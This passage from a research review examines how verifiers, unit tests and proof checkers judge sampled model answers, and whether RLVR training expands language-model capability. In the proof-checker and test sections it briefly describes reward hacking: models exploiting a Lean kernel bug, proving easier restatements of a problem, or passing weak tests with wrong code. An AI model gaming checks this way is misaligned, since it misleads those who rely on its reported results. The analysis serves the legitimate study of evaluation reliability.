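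| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The final-answer verifier did worse than voting on all three school examinations and much better on the contests. This would be expected if the right answer is usually the most common one on easier problems but often isn't on harder ones. The two verifiers had different training data, so the table does not cleanly compare labelling methods. In a smaller experiment with matched data, step labels still gave better results at every amount of data tested.

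Labelling steps by hand is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, produced the labels by sampling. They cut a solution off after each step, had the model complete it several times, and scored the step by the share of completions that reached the correct answer. Training the verifier on these scores instead of on final answers raised accuracy by 4.16 percentage points on MATH but only 0.67 on GSM8K. Majority voting was still slightly more accurate on MATH, possibly because the verifier was a smaller model than the generator. With several of their verifiers, accuracy began to fall before the pool reached 128 samples, so over-optimisation can begin with far fewer samples than it did for Cobbe and colleagues.

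### Verifiers that reason before judging

Verifiers from 2021 to 2024 mostly produced a score directly. More recent ones often write out an analysis first, and the same model can both answer and judge. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 samples per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and had the model check each sample up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. The method selected the sample that passed most often, comparing the leading samples directly when their scores were close.

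On one problem from the 2024 AIME, only one of the 200 samples gave the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave 1, so a majority vote would have chosen 1. The correct sample passed 98% of its checks, compared with 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the answer 1. Correct samples were as rare here as Codex's were on the unscrambling exercise, and the system identified the correct one without tests.

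Selection also became more accurate as the pool grew, even when Zhao and colleagues counted only problems with at least one correct sample. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution written clearly enough to check. Their result is compatible with the fall that Cobbe and colleagues found, which began only after 400 samples, because Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200.

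The procedure was expensive, at about $650 per AIME problem without shortcuts. Simply asking a model to pick the correct solution worked far less well. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct and incorrect solutions that had been hard for Gemini to tell apart. GPT-4o picked the correct one 43% of the time, which is worse than chance, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so 84.5% of the time.

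*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found the same weakness in self-checking. Across four benchmarks, models that verified 100 of their own samples averaged 66.9% accuracy, below the 68.4% from submitting the first sample. The paper's method, Weaver, which weights and combines the scores of many imperfect verifiers, reached 87.7%.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a reasoning verifier to agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash analysed two attempts at a task and rated each from 1 to 20. Kwok and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of taking the most likely one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, judges that gave a single rating scored the two attempts equally in 27% of comparisons, and averaging removed these ties.

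The last column below gives the share of the gap between one sample and pass@k that each verifier closed:

| Source of samples and benchmark | Samples | One sample | Vote | Verifier | pass@k | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH | 200 | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 200 | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Weaver, MATH | 100 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
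| Llama 3.3 70B with Weaver, GPQA Diamond | 100 | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | – | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Three models, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | – | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

On mathematics and science questions, good verifiers now close well over half of the gap. On MATH, though, voting had already closed most of the gap for Gemini, and checking closed only a fifth of what remained. On a set of olympiad questions, checking did slightly worse than voting. The results for agents are weaker, even though the pools of candidates are tiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the one-sample figure is an average over three models. The best of them scored 76.8% alone, and choosing among all three added only 1.4 points.

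A verifier can also raise the score by solving the problem itself and then picking the sample that matches its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this on questions about videos by measuring how much a verifier gains from seeing the candidate answers. Across five verifiers, the weakest gained the most, and weak verifiers sometimes responded to an answer's position in the list instead of the video. When a verifier solves the problem itself, the higher score reflects its ability more than that of the model that produced the samples. This is especially concerning on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, where a model can include the right option among its samples by guessing.

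Training verifiers for a particular task still works well. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained verifier chose among 32 samples on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both correct and incorrect samples, voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the verifier. Countdown is an easy case for a verifier, however, because simple arithmetic is enough to check a solution.

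*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its own answers, then combining its scores with a vote, consistently improved results in mathematics. Training it to check answers also made it better at solving problems, by about as much as training it directly to solve them.

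## Tests that accept wrong answers

Pass@k on code counts a program as correct if it passes the unit tests, even though they check only a few inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a HumanEval exercise in which the program must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Unit tests accept a wrong program when none of their inputs exposes the mistake, unlike trained verifiers, which fail when wrong answers look convincing.

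### How many accepted programs are wrong

Li and colleagues measured the problem while building AlphaCode. For each set of tests, they took 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each:

| Benchmark | Samples per problem | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 200 | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 10,000 | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
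| CodeContests, original tests | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 1,000,000 | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These are rough estimates. With only 50 programs, the true figure for HumanEval could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

To make new tests for CodeContests, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped validation and test problems with too few tests, so that a program that always prints "YES" could not pass. Together these steps cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

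This audit puts only a lower limit on true coverage, because when it finds a wrong program, another accepted sample for the same problem may have been right. If the HumanEval figure also held for the largest Codex model, its true pass@100 would be between 51% and the reported 72.3%.

Wrong programs that pass the tests inflate pass@k more as the number of samples grows, because one accepted sample is enough to count a problem as solved. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one in 1,000 of its wrong programs passes the tests. The problem will count as solved about 10% of the time with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000.

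### A ceiling on resampling

Weak tests also limit what a user can achieve by drawing samples until one passes. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, and that the tests accept every right sample and a fraction e of the wrong ones. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability p, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)e. The first accepted sample is therefore right with probability:

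p / (p + (1 − p)e)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. A larger budget makes it more likely that something will pass, but each draw is independent, so a sample that passes on the thousandth attempt is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first. The table gives the chance that an accepted sample is right:

| Chance that a sample is right (p) | e = 0.05 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 |
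|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.005 | 9% | 33% | 83% |

If the tests accept a fraction e of wrong programs, passing them multiplies the odds that a sample is right by 1/e. When the chance p that a sample is right is small, an accepted sample is more likely right than wrong only if e is smaller than about p. Codex solved the unscrambling exercise once in 200 samples, so if the tests accepted one in 200 wrong programs, a program that passed would have an even chance of being correct.

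e depends on the model as well as the tests, since a model that keeps repeating a mistake the tests miss will keep passing. It also differs from the percentages in Li and colleagues' audit, which are shares of the accepted programs. Even if tests catch 95% of wrong programs, half of the programs they accept can still be wrong.

### Weaker models and the cost of errors

Stroebl and colleagues studied this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend these benchmarks with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted an accepted program as right only if it also passed the extended tests. They had at least 200 samples per task for each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

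Models with lower single-sample accuracy had a larger share of their accepted programs fail the extended tests. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked sample from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling against the original tests would let that model match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy.

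Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. The formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption, because a lower p reduces the share of accepted programs that are correct even when e is the same for every model. So their result doesn't show that weaker models make mistakes that are harder to catch.

They also asked how many attempts are worth making when wrong answers are penalized. They gave a system 1 point for a right program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no deduction for computation. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

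The limit is so low because easy tasks produce an accepted program early, which leaves mostly hard ones for later attempts. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per sample, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Those values give the following results, as percentages of all tasks:

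| Attempt | First accepted program is right | First accepted program is wrong | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, no more than two attempts are worth making. Real models varied more than this. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, so the best limit on attempts was much higher when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

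Wrong programs that passed the tests were also less readable. For every model tested, when the researchers asked for a particular naming style, short lines or a comment on every line, these programs followed the instructions less often than correct ones. Readability might therefore help filter out wrong programs that pass, though the researchers did not try this.

### Verifiers that give a score

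Many verifiers give a score, and the user decides how high a score to require. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, worked out how accuracy depends on that choice. At any threshold, the verifier accepts some share T of right answers and some share F of wrong ones. A stricter threshold lowers both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F for every threshold, and the ceiling becomes:

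pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

A stricter threshold improves accuracy only if it raises the ratio of T to F. As the threshold tightens, this ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, where T and F are both zero. If that slope is 20, the limit on accuracy is the same as for tests with e = 0.05, which is 51% when p is 0.05. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the slope grows without limit near the starting point or some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

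Dorner and colleagues compared best-of-n with rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a sample's score reaches a threshold. The accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the budget grows. With smaller budgets, rejection sampling does at least as well for the same average number of samples, provided that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be right.

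Suppose half of a model's samples are right and the verifier is perfect. Rejection sampling needs two samples on average and always ends with a right answer. Best-of-2 also uses two samples, but both are wrong a quarter of the time, so it succeeds only 75% of the time. Rejection sampling does better because it stops early on lucky runs and keeps sampling on unlucky ones. However, users cannot fix the number of samples in advance and cannot easily draw them in parallel.

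Over-optimisation can occur only if the curve is not concave. It is hard to predict from results with few samples, because those depend mostly on how the verifier treats low-scoring answers, while results with many samples depend on its highest scores. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers did almost equally well when choosing among up to three samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples increased.

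### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, a grader that checks only the final answer is the counterpart of a weak test. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen models for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one solution, the model assumed three values of an unknown function and derived the right answer from them.

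Faulty solutions were more common on harder benchmarks, and general-purpose models produced more of them than models trained for mathematics. On AIME problems, even a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model produced them less often than Llama-3.1-70B, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Drawing more samples did not remove the problem.

Part of the selection gap in mathematics, the difference between pass@k and best-of-n, comes from solutions with faulty reasoning. When Wang and colleagues counted only sound solutions, pass@k fell more than best-of-n did, so the gap shrank.

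This seems to conflict with the earlier readings of rare successes, which found mostly sound reasoning, but the studies used different standards. Yue and colleagues checked whether the model produced at least one sound solution to a problem, while Wang and colleagues judged individual solutions and counted a large gap in the working as a fault. A model that skips steps may still be able to fill them in. Wang and colleagues also did not test models trained to write long chains of thought, so their rates may not apply to current reasoning models.

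### Tests that reject right answers

Tests can also be too strict or give inconsistent results. In the repeated-sampling experiments on SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail it on another. On two issues, some patches left the items of a Python set in no fixed order, so they passed on some runs and failed on others. In CodeContests, 122 of the test problems came with Python solutions listed as correct, and on 35 of these problems the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Others have tests with invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem promises a positive number. Many of these inputs were created by altering existing tests, the same method that caught wrong programs.

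If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some right ones only means that the user has to draw more samples. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the chance that an accepted sample is right, however many samples the user draws. For example, suppose that 5% of samples are right (p = 0.05) and the tests accept 5% of the wrong ones (e = 0.05). If the tests also reject half of the right samples, the chance that an accepted sample is right falls from 51% to 34%.

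Both kinds of error, accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones, appeared when researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had checked. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write additional tests. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (20%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first had to correct new tests for 53 of the 500 issues because those tests depended on details of the reference patch. The original tests of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, had similar faults. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision that changed 102 of the benchmark's tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details that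 the task did not specify.

Stronger models also benefit from weak tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues. They then had language models search for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the reference patches, and its patches passed this second check on only 58.2% of the issues. If all the patches that failed the second check were wrong, the original tests had accepted about 64% of the model's wrong patches. That may be an overestimate, because a patch can reasonably differ from the reference on inputs that the issue does not mention.

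### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are much closer to an oracle. Lean, for example, checks every step of a formal proof and should reject any invalid proof of the formal statement. If it does, e in the ceiling formula is zero, and even one success in 10,000 samples is real.

Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. Random sampling is unlikely to produce such an exploit by accident, though a model trained to get proofs accepted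 might find one.

A more common risk is that the formal statement does not match the original problem. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that a model may rewrite a problem in an easier form and prove that instead. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in software, where a formal specification states what a program must do. Only 56% of the specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote passed their audit, and most of the failures left out part of the required behaviour. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of issues the model resolved rose from 85% to 95%. Benchmarks such as MiniF2F avoid part of this risk by supplying the formal statement, so the only remaining risk is that its human translators made a mistake.

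### Which scores indicate capability

A high pass@k is good evidence of capability only if wrong answers pass much less often than once in k samples. Coverage on MiniF2F meets this standard even at 10,000 samples, as long as the formal statements are correct. With the added tests, AlphaCode's CodeContests scores are also good evidence that its models could write correct programs, though many of those programs were too slow for a contest. HumanEval's tests are weaker, but even the low estimate of Codex's pass@100, 51%, is far above its pass@1 of 28.8%. Much of the gain from repeated sampling therefore reflected real ability.

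Scores that depend on the rarest successes are much less reliable. Codex solved 3.2% of competition-level APPS problems with 1,000 samples, but the true figure could be as low as 1.3% if the audit's error rate applied. Pythia-160M's score of 57% on MATH with 10,000 samples is even less reliable, because the graders checked only final answers. Evaluators would need to read some of the accepted solutions to the rarely solved problems before treating such scores as evidence of capability.

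## Training that turns rare successes into reliable ones

Repeated sampling does not change the model, so anyone who relies on it must generate many samples and find the correct one for every new problem. Developers can instead do this work once, during training. They sample answers to problems, check them with an answer key or a set of tests, keep or reward the correct ones, adjust the model to make such answers more probable, and repeat. After training, a single sample is much more likely to be correct, so the model can be used without the answer key or tests.

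### From filtered samples to RLVR

The simplest version is rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which discards the wrong samples and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares plain RFT, which takes all its samples from the original model, with online RFT, which takes them from the current model, so that each improvement affects the next batch. The two did about equally well at first, but online RFT did clearly better later in training, when the current model's samples differed more from the original's.

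The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also learns from wrong answers. GRPO draws a group of samples for each problem, gives each one a reward, and calculates its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes samples with a positive advantage more probable and samples with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 8 samples in a group of 16 are correct, each correct sample has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26, so the update reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

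DeepSeek's researchers took their rewards from a model they had trained to judge answers. RLVR usually takes the reward from an automatic check instead, such as comparing the final answer with the key or running unit tests. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for RLVR and notes that RLVR works only where such a check exists, as in mathematics and competitive programming. Errors in the check do more lasting harm in training than in evaluation, because if weak tests accept a wrong program, the update makes similar programs more common.

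### Why one success in a hundred matters

RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if one turns up in the group. The chance of that depends on the model's success probability and the group size:

| Success probability | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

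If every sample in a group fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on that update. The same happens if every sample succeeds. The table covers a single visit to a problem, but training usually includes several, and progress on easier problems may raise the success probability on harder ones between visits. A problem that starts with a success probability of 1 in 100 will therefore probably affect an update at some point, while one that starts at 1 in 10,000 may never do so.

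Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, gives a formula for an idealised version of this training, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. In the simplest case, with a penalty of strength λ, training changes a problem's success probability from p to q as follows:

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/λ) × p / (1 − p)

Training thus multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. A factor of 891 would raise the success rate on one problem from 1% to 90% and on another from 0.01% to 8%. An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 would have seen almost no difference between the two before training.

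Some researchers now use pass@k to plan training. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats a high pass@k as a sign that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a problem. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pass@k on the training problems to judge whether RLVR alone is likely to work. If the score is low, the paper recommends fine-tuning on worked examples first. This check can save time, since RLVR took more than seven hours to reach its best result on one task, matching patients to clinical trials. For tasks with only a few possible answers, the paper uses a stricter score to limit the effect of guessing.

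### Two findings from early 2024

After GRPO training, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. To understand why the training had worked, DeepSeek's researchers compared the model before and after GRPO. Its majority-vote accuracy had risen on both benchmarks, but its pass@k had not. They concluded that training had made correct answers more likely among those the model already tended to give, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from an earlier training stage and used a simple sampling method that explored little.

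A month later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, made the case for latent capability more forcefully. They tested LLaMA-2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on about 7,500 problems from each benchmark:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.5% | 7.9% |
| At least one correct in 256 samples | 97.7% | 72.0% |
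| One answer, after much more fine-tuning | 82.6% | 40.6% |

For the last row, they used up to 960,000 new problems. As they added data, single-answer accuracy kept rising while pass@256 levelled off, which they took to mean that the model was becoming more reliable without becoming more capable.

The pass@256 scores correctly indicated that single answers could improve a great deal. They are weaker evidence that the ability was already there, partly because lucky guesses count towards the 72.0%. Another reason is that GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, wrote the new problems and their solutions, so LLaMA-2 may have learned new methods from it. Hundreds of thousands of worked solutions are also a lot of training for bringing out an existing ability.

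### The claim that the base model sets the limit

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek's finding held more widely. They compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RLVR | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
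| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Minerva here is a set of problems that Google's researchers used to test their model, also called Minerva. The mathematics experiments compared base models with public models that other researchers had trained directly from them, mostly with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Both models in each pair used the same prompt, without worked examples, and a temperature of 0.6.

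The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. One trained model was nearly 30 points ahead with one sample but eventually fell behind. The same pattern appeared for code and for problems with images.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this crossover. Yue and colleagues read solutions to rarely solved problems and found that the reasoning behind the base models' successes was mostly sound. Results for the trained models were similar. The trained models had at least one sound solution on 23 of 25 GSM8K problems and 4 of 6 AIME problems, one fewer than the base models in each case. On image problems, both had one on 7 of 8. The same crossover appeared in code, where a guess is very unlikely to be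 correct.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not create new reasoning abilities and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Training increased both the number of problems that the model solved almost every time and the number that it never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

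"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) compares reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

If the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling, RLVR remained far below it. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, and each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, as did sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, but the base model still scored higher at large k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also describes trained models doing better with one attempt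 and base models often doing better with many.

### Longer training and stricter scoring

One reply was that the training had been too short. Researchers at NVIDIA developed ProRL, which runs RLVR for much longer, and reported that the trained model found solutions the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling, particularly on tasks where the base model had been weak. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the model stopped improving or got worse.

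*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* instead attributes the crossovers to pass@k as a measure. If the base model's extra successes come from bad reasoning, pass@k can hide an improvement in reasoning. The objection is reasonable for mathematics, but it doesn't explain the crossovers in code. The paper's evidence also depends on CoT-Pass@k, whose judge Taşaltı and colleagues found unreliable.

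### Larger models and less familiar tasks

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that the outcome varied with the model and the task. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six areas. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller trained model fell behind its base model at k = 64, but the larger one stayed ahead at every k they tested. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic puzzle in which the solver combines clues about position and identity, both trained models solved more problems than their base models, even with many samples.

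Cheng and colleagues suggest that RLVR brings out existing knowledge on familiar tasks and teaches new skills on unfamiliar ones. In a separate experiment, they trained models on 3,000 problems from one area at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science, which are common in training text, rose even when models trained on problems from other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, tables and predicting what a program will do improved substantially only with training on that kind of task.

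In some experiments, training with random or deliberately wrong rewards raised mathematics scores, mainly for Qwen models. Such rewards contain little or no information about which answers are right, so most of the ability must already have been present before training. The results are good evidence of latent capability in those models, but they may not apply to others.

The comparison of pass@k curves is less certain than the experiment on separate areas. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Cheng and colleagues by default sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, which can hide rare solutions. When they loosened this limit, the trained model's pass@k at large k improved.

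### Agents and guided training

RLVR might be better able to teach a model something new when the model uses tools, because an agent has to combine several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions whose second search depended on the result of the first, the base model scored 36.3% with one attempt and the trained agent scored 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained agent scored 81% and the base model 77%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

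The four-point lead comes from five questions that only the RLVR agent solved and one that only the base model solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mostly shifted probability towards search strategies the base model already used. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more convincing. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, solved only 73 of the 100 questions. The RLVR agent solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two solved.

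*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* directly addresses the problem of groups with no successes. Its method draws up to 256 samples per training problem to find problems that the model solves rarely or not at all. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of them, ten that the original model solved rarely and ten that it did not solve within 256 samples. The method fine-tunes the original model on these solutions, applies RLVR, and repeats the cycle twice more.

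Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the new models solved 226, though they failed 38 other cases that the base models had solved. Plain RLVR's effect varied widely despite the small average change. It cut a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4% but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%.

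This is partly distillation, since a stronger model wrote some of the solutions. But about 60 worked examples per model are few enough to fit the Codex paper's definition of capability, so some of the newly solved problems may already have been within the model's latent capability. If so, the 256 failures in a row understated what the model could do.

### Which crossovers survive closer measurement

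Most of these papers judged crossovers by looking at two curves. In September 2026, Yang asked how many of those crossovers could be noise. In a real crossover, the trained model is clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at some larger k. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because the estimates all reuse the same samples. Yang instead compared the two models problem by problem and calculated one margin of error for the whole curve.

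Yang ran this test on nine public models, with limits of between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one crossover passed, and it no longer did after Yang corrected for the number of tests. Four of the nine were trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four fell behind their base models somewhere between k = 25 and k = 74, but by small margins. The 32-billion-parameter model was 2.1 points behind at k = 128, compared with about 9 on Minerva. A crossover that fails the test could still be real, because small losses are hard to detect even with 1,000 problems.

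The token limit alone could create or remove a crossover, because answers cut off by the limit count as wrong and base models tend to ramble. On one set of problems, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of a base model's answers but only 12% of those from DeepScaleR, its trained version. The two models' curves did not cross at that limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, though chance could explain the result, and at 32,000 the crossover was statistically clear.

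Yang then tested four reasoning models on 1,060 new competition problems with 128 samples each and the 32,000-token limit. The last two columns count the problems that only one model of each pair solved:

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Only base model | Only trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
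| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

Of the four models, only the two smaller ones have genuine crossovers. ProRL, whose developers claimed that long training had taken it past its base model, is among those that fell behind, although their claim also covered tasks other than mathematics. All four models solved some problems that their base models missed in 128 attempts.

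To remove differences between public models, Yang also trained several models from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples on the hardest ones. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. At k = 4,096, they solved only 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while one of them had gained 23 points at k = 1. A model fine-tuned on written solutions gained about half as much at k = 1 but still solved 24 more problems than the base model at k = 4,096.

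*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron showed no such loss up to k = 128, though one could still appear with more samples. Where losses occur, Yang's results suggest they are small compared with the gains in reliability.

### How training can lose a problem

In the idealised formula, no problem becomes harder, so the trained model would have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k. Real training also tends to concentrate probability on answers that the model already favours. Yang's full formula accounts for this by raising the base model's probability for every answer to a power greater than 1.

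Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of two problems correctly. On the first, its mistakes are spread over 90 wrong answers at 1% each. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the chance of success to 53% on the first problem and lowers it to 1.2% on the second. Rewarding correct answers raises the chance of success on both problems, but the second is much harder to correct because the model strongly favors one wrong answer. Majority voting would also favor that wrong answer.

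Yang found such pairs in practice. The base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems that the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models had stopped solving, more than half of their answers were the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, ProRL finished correctly only 17% of the time.

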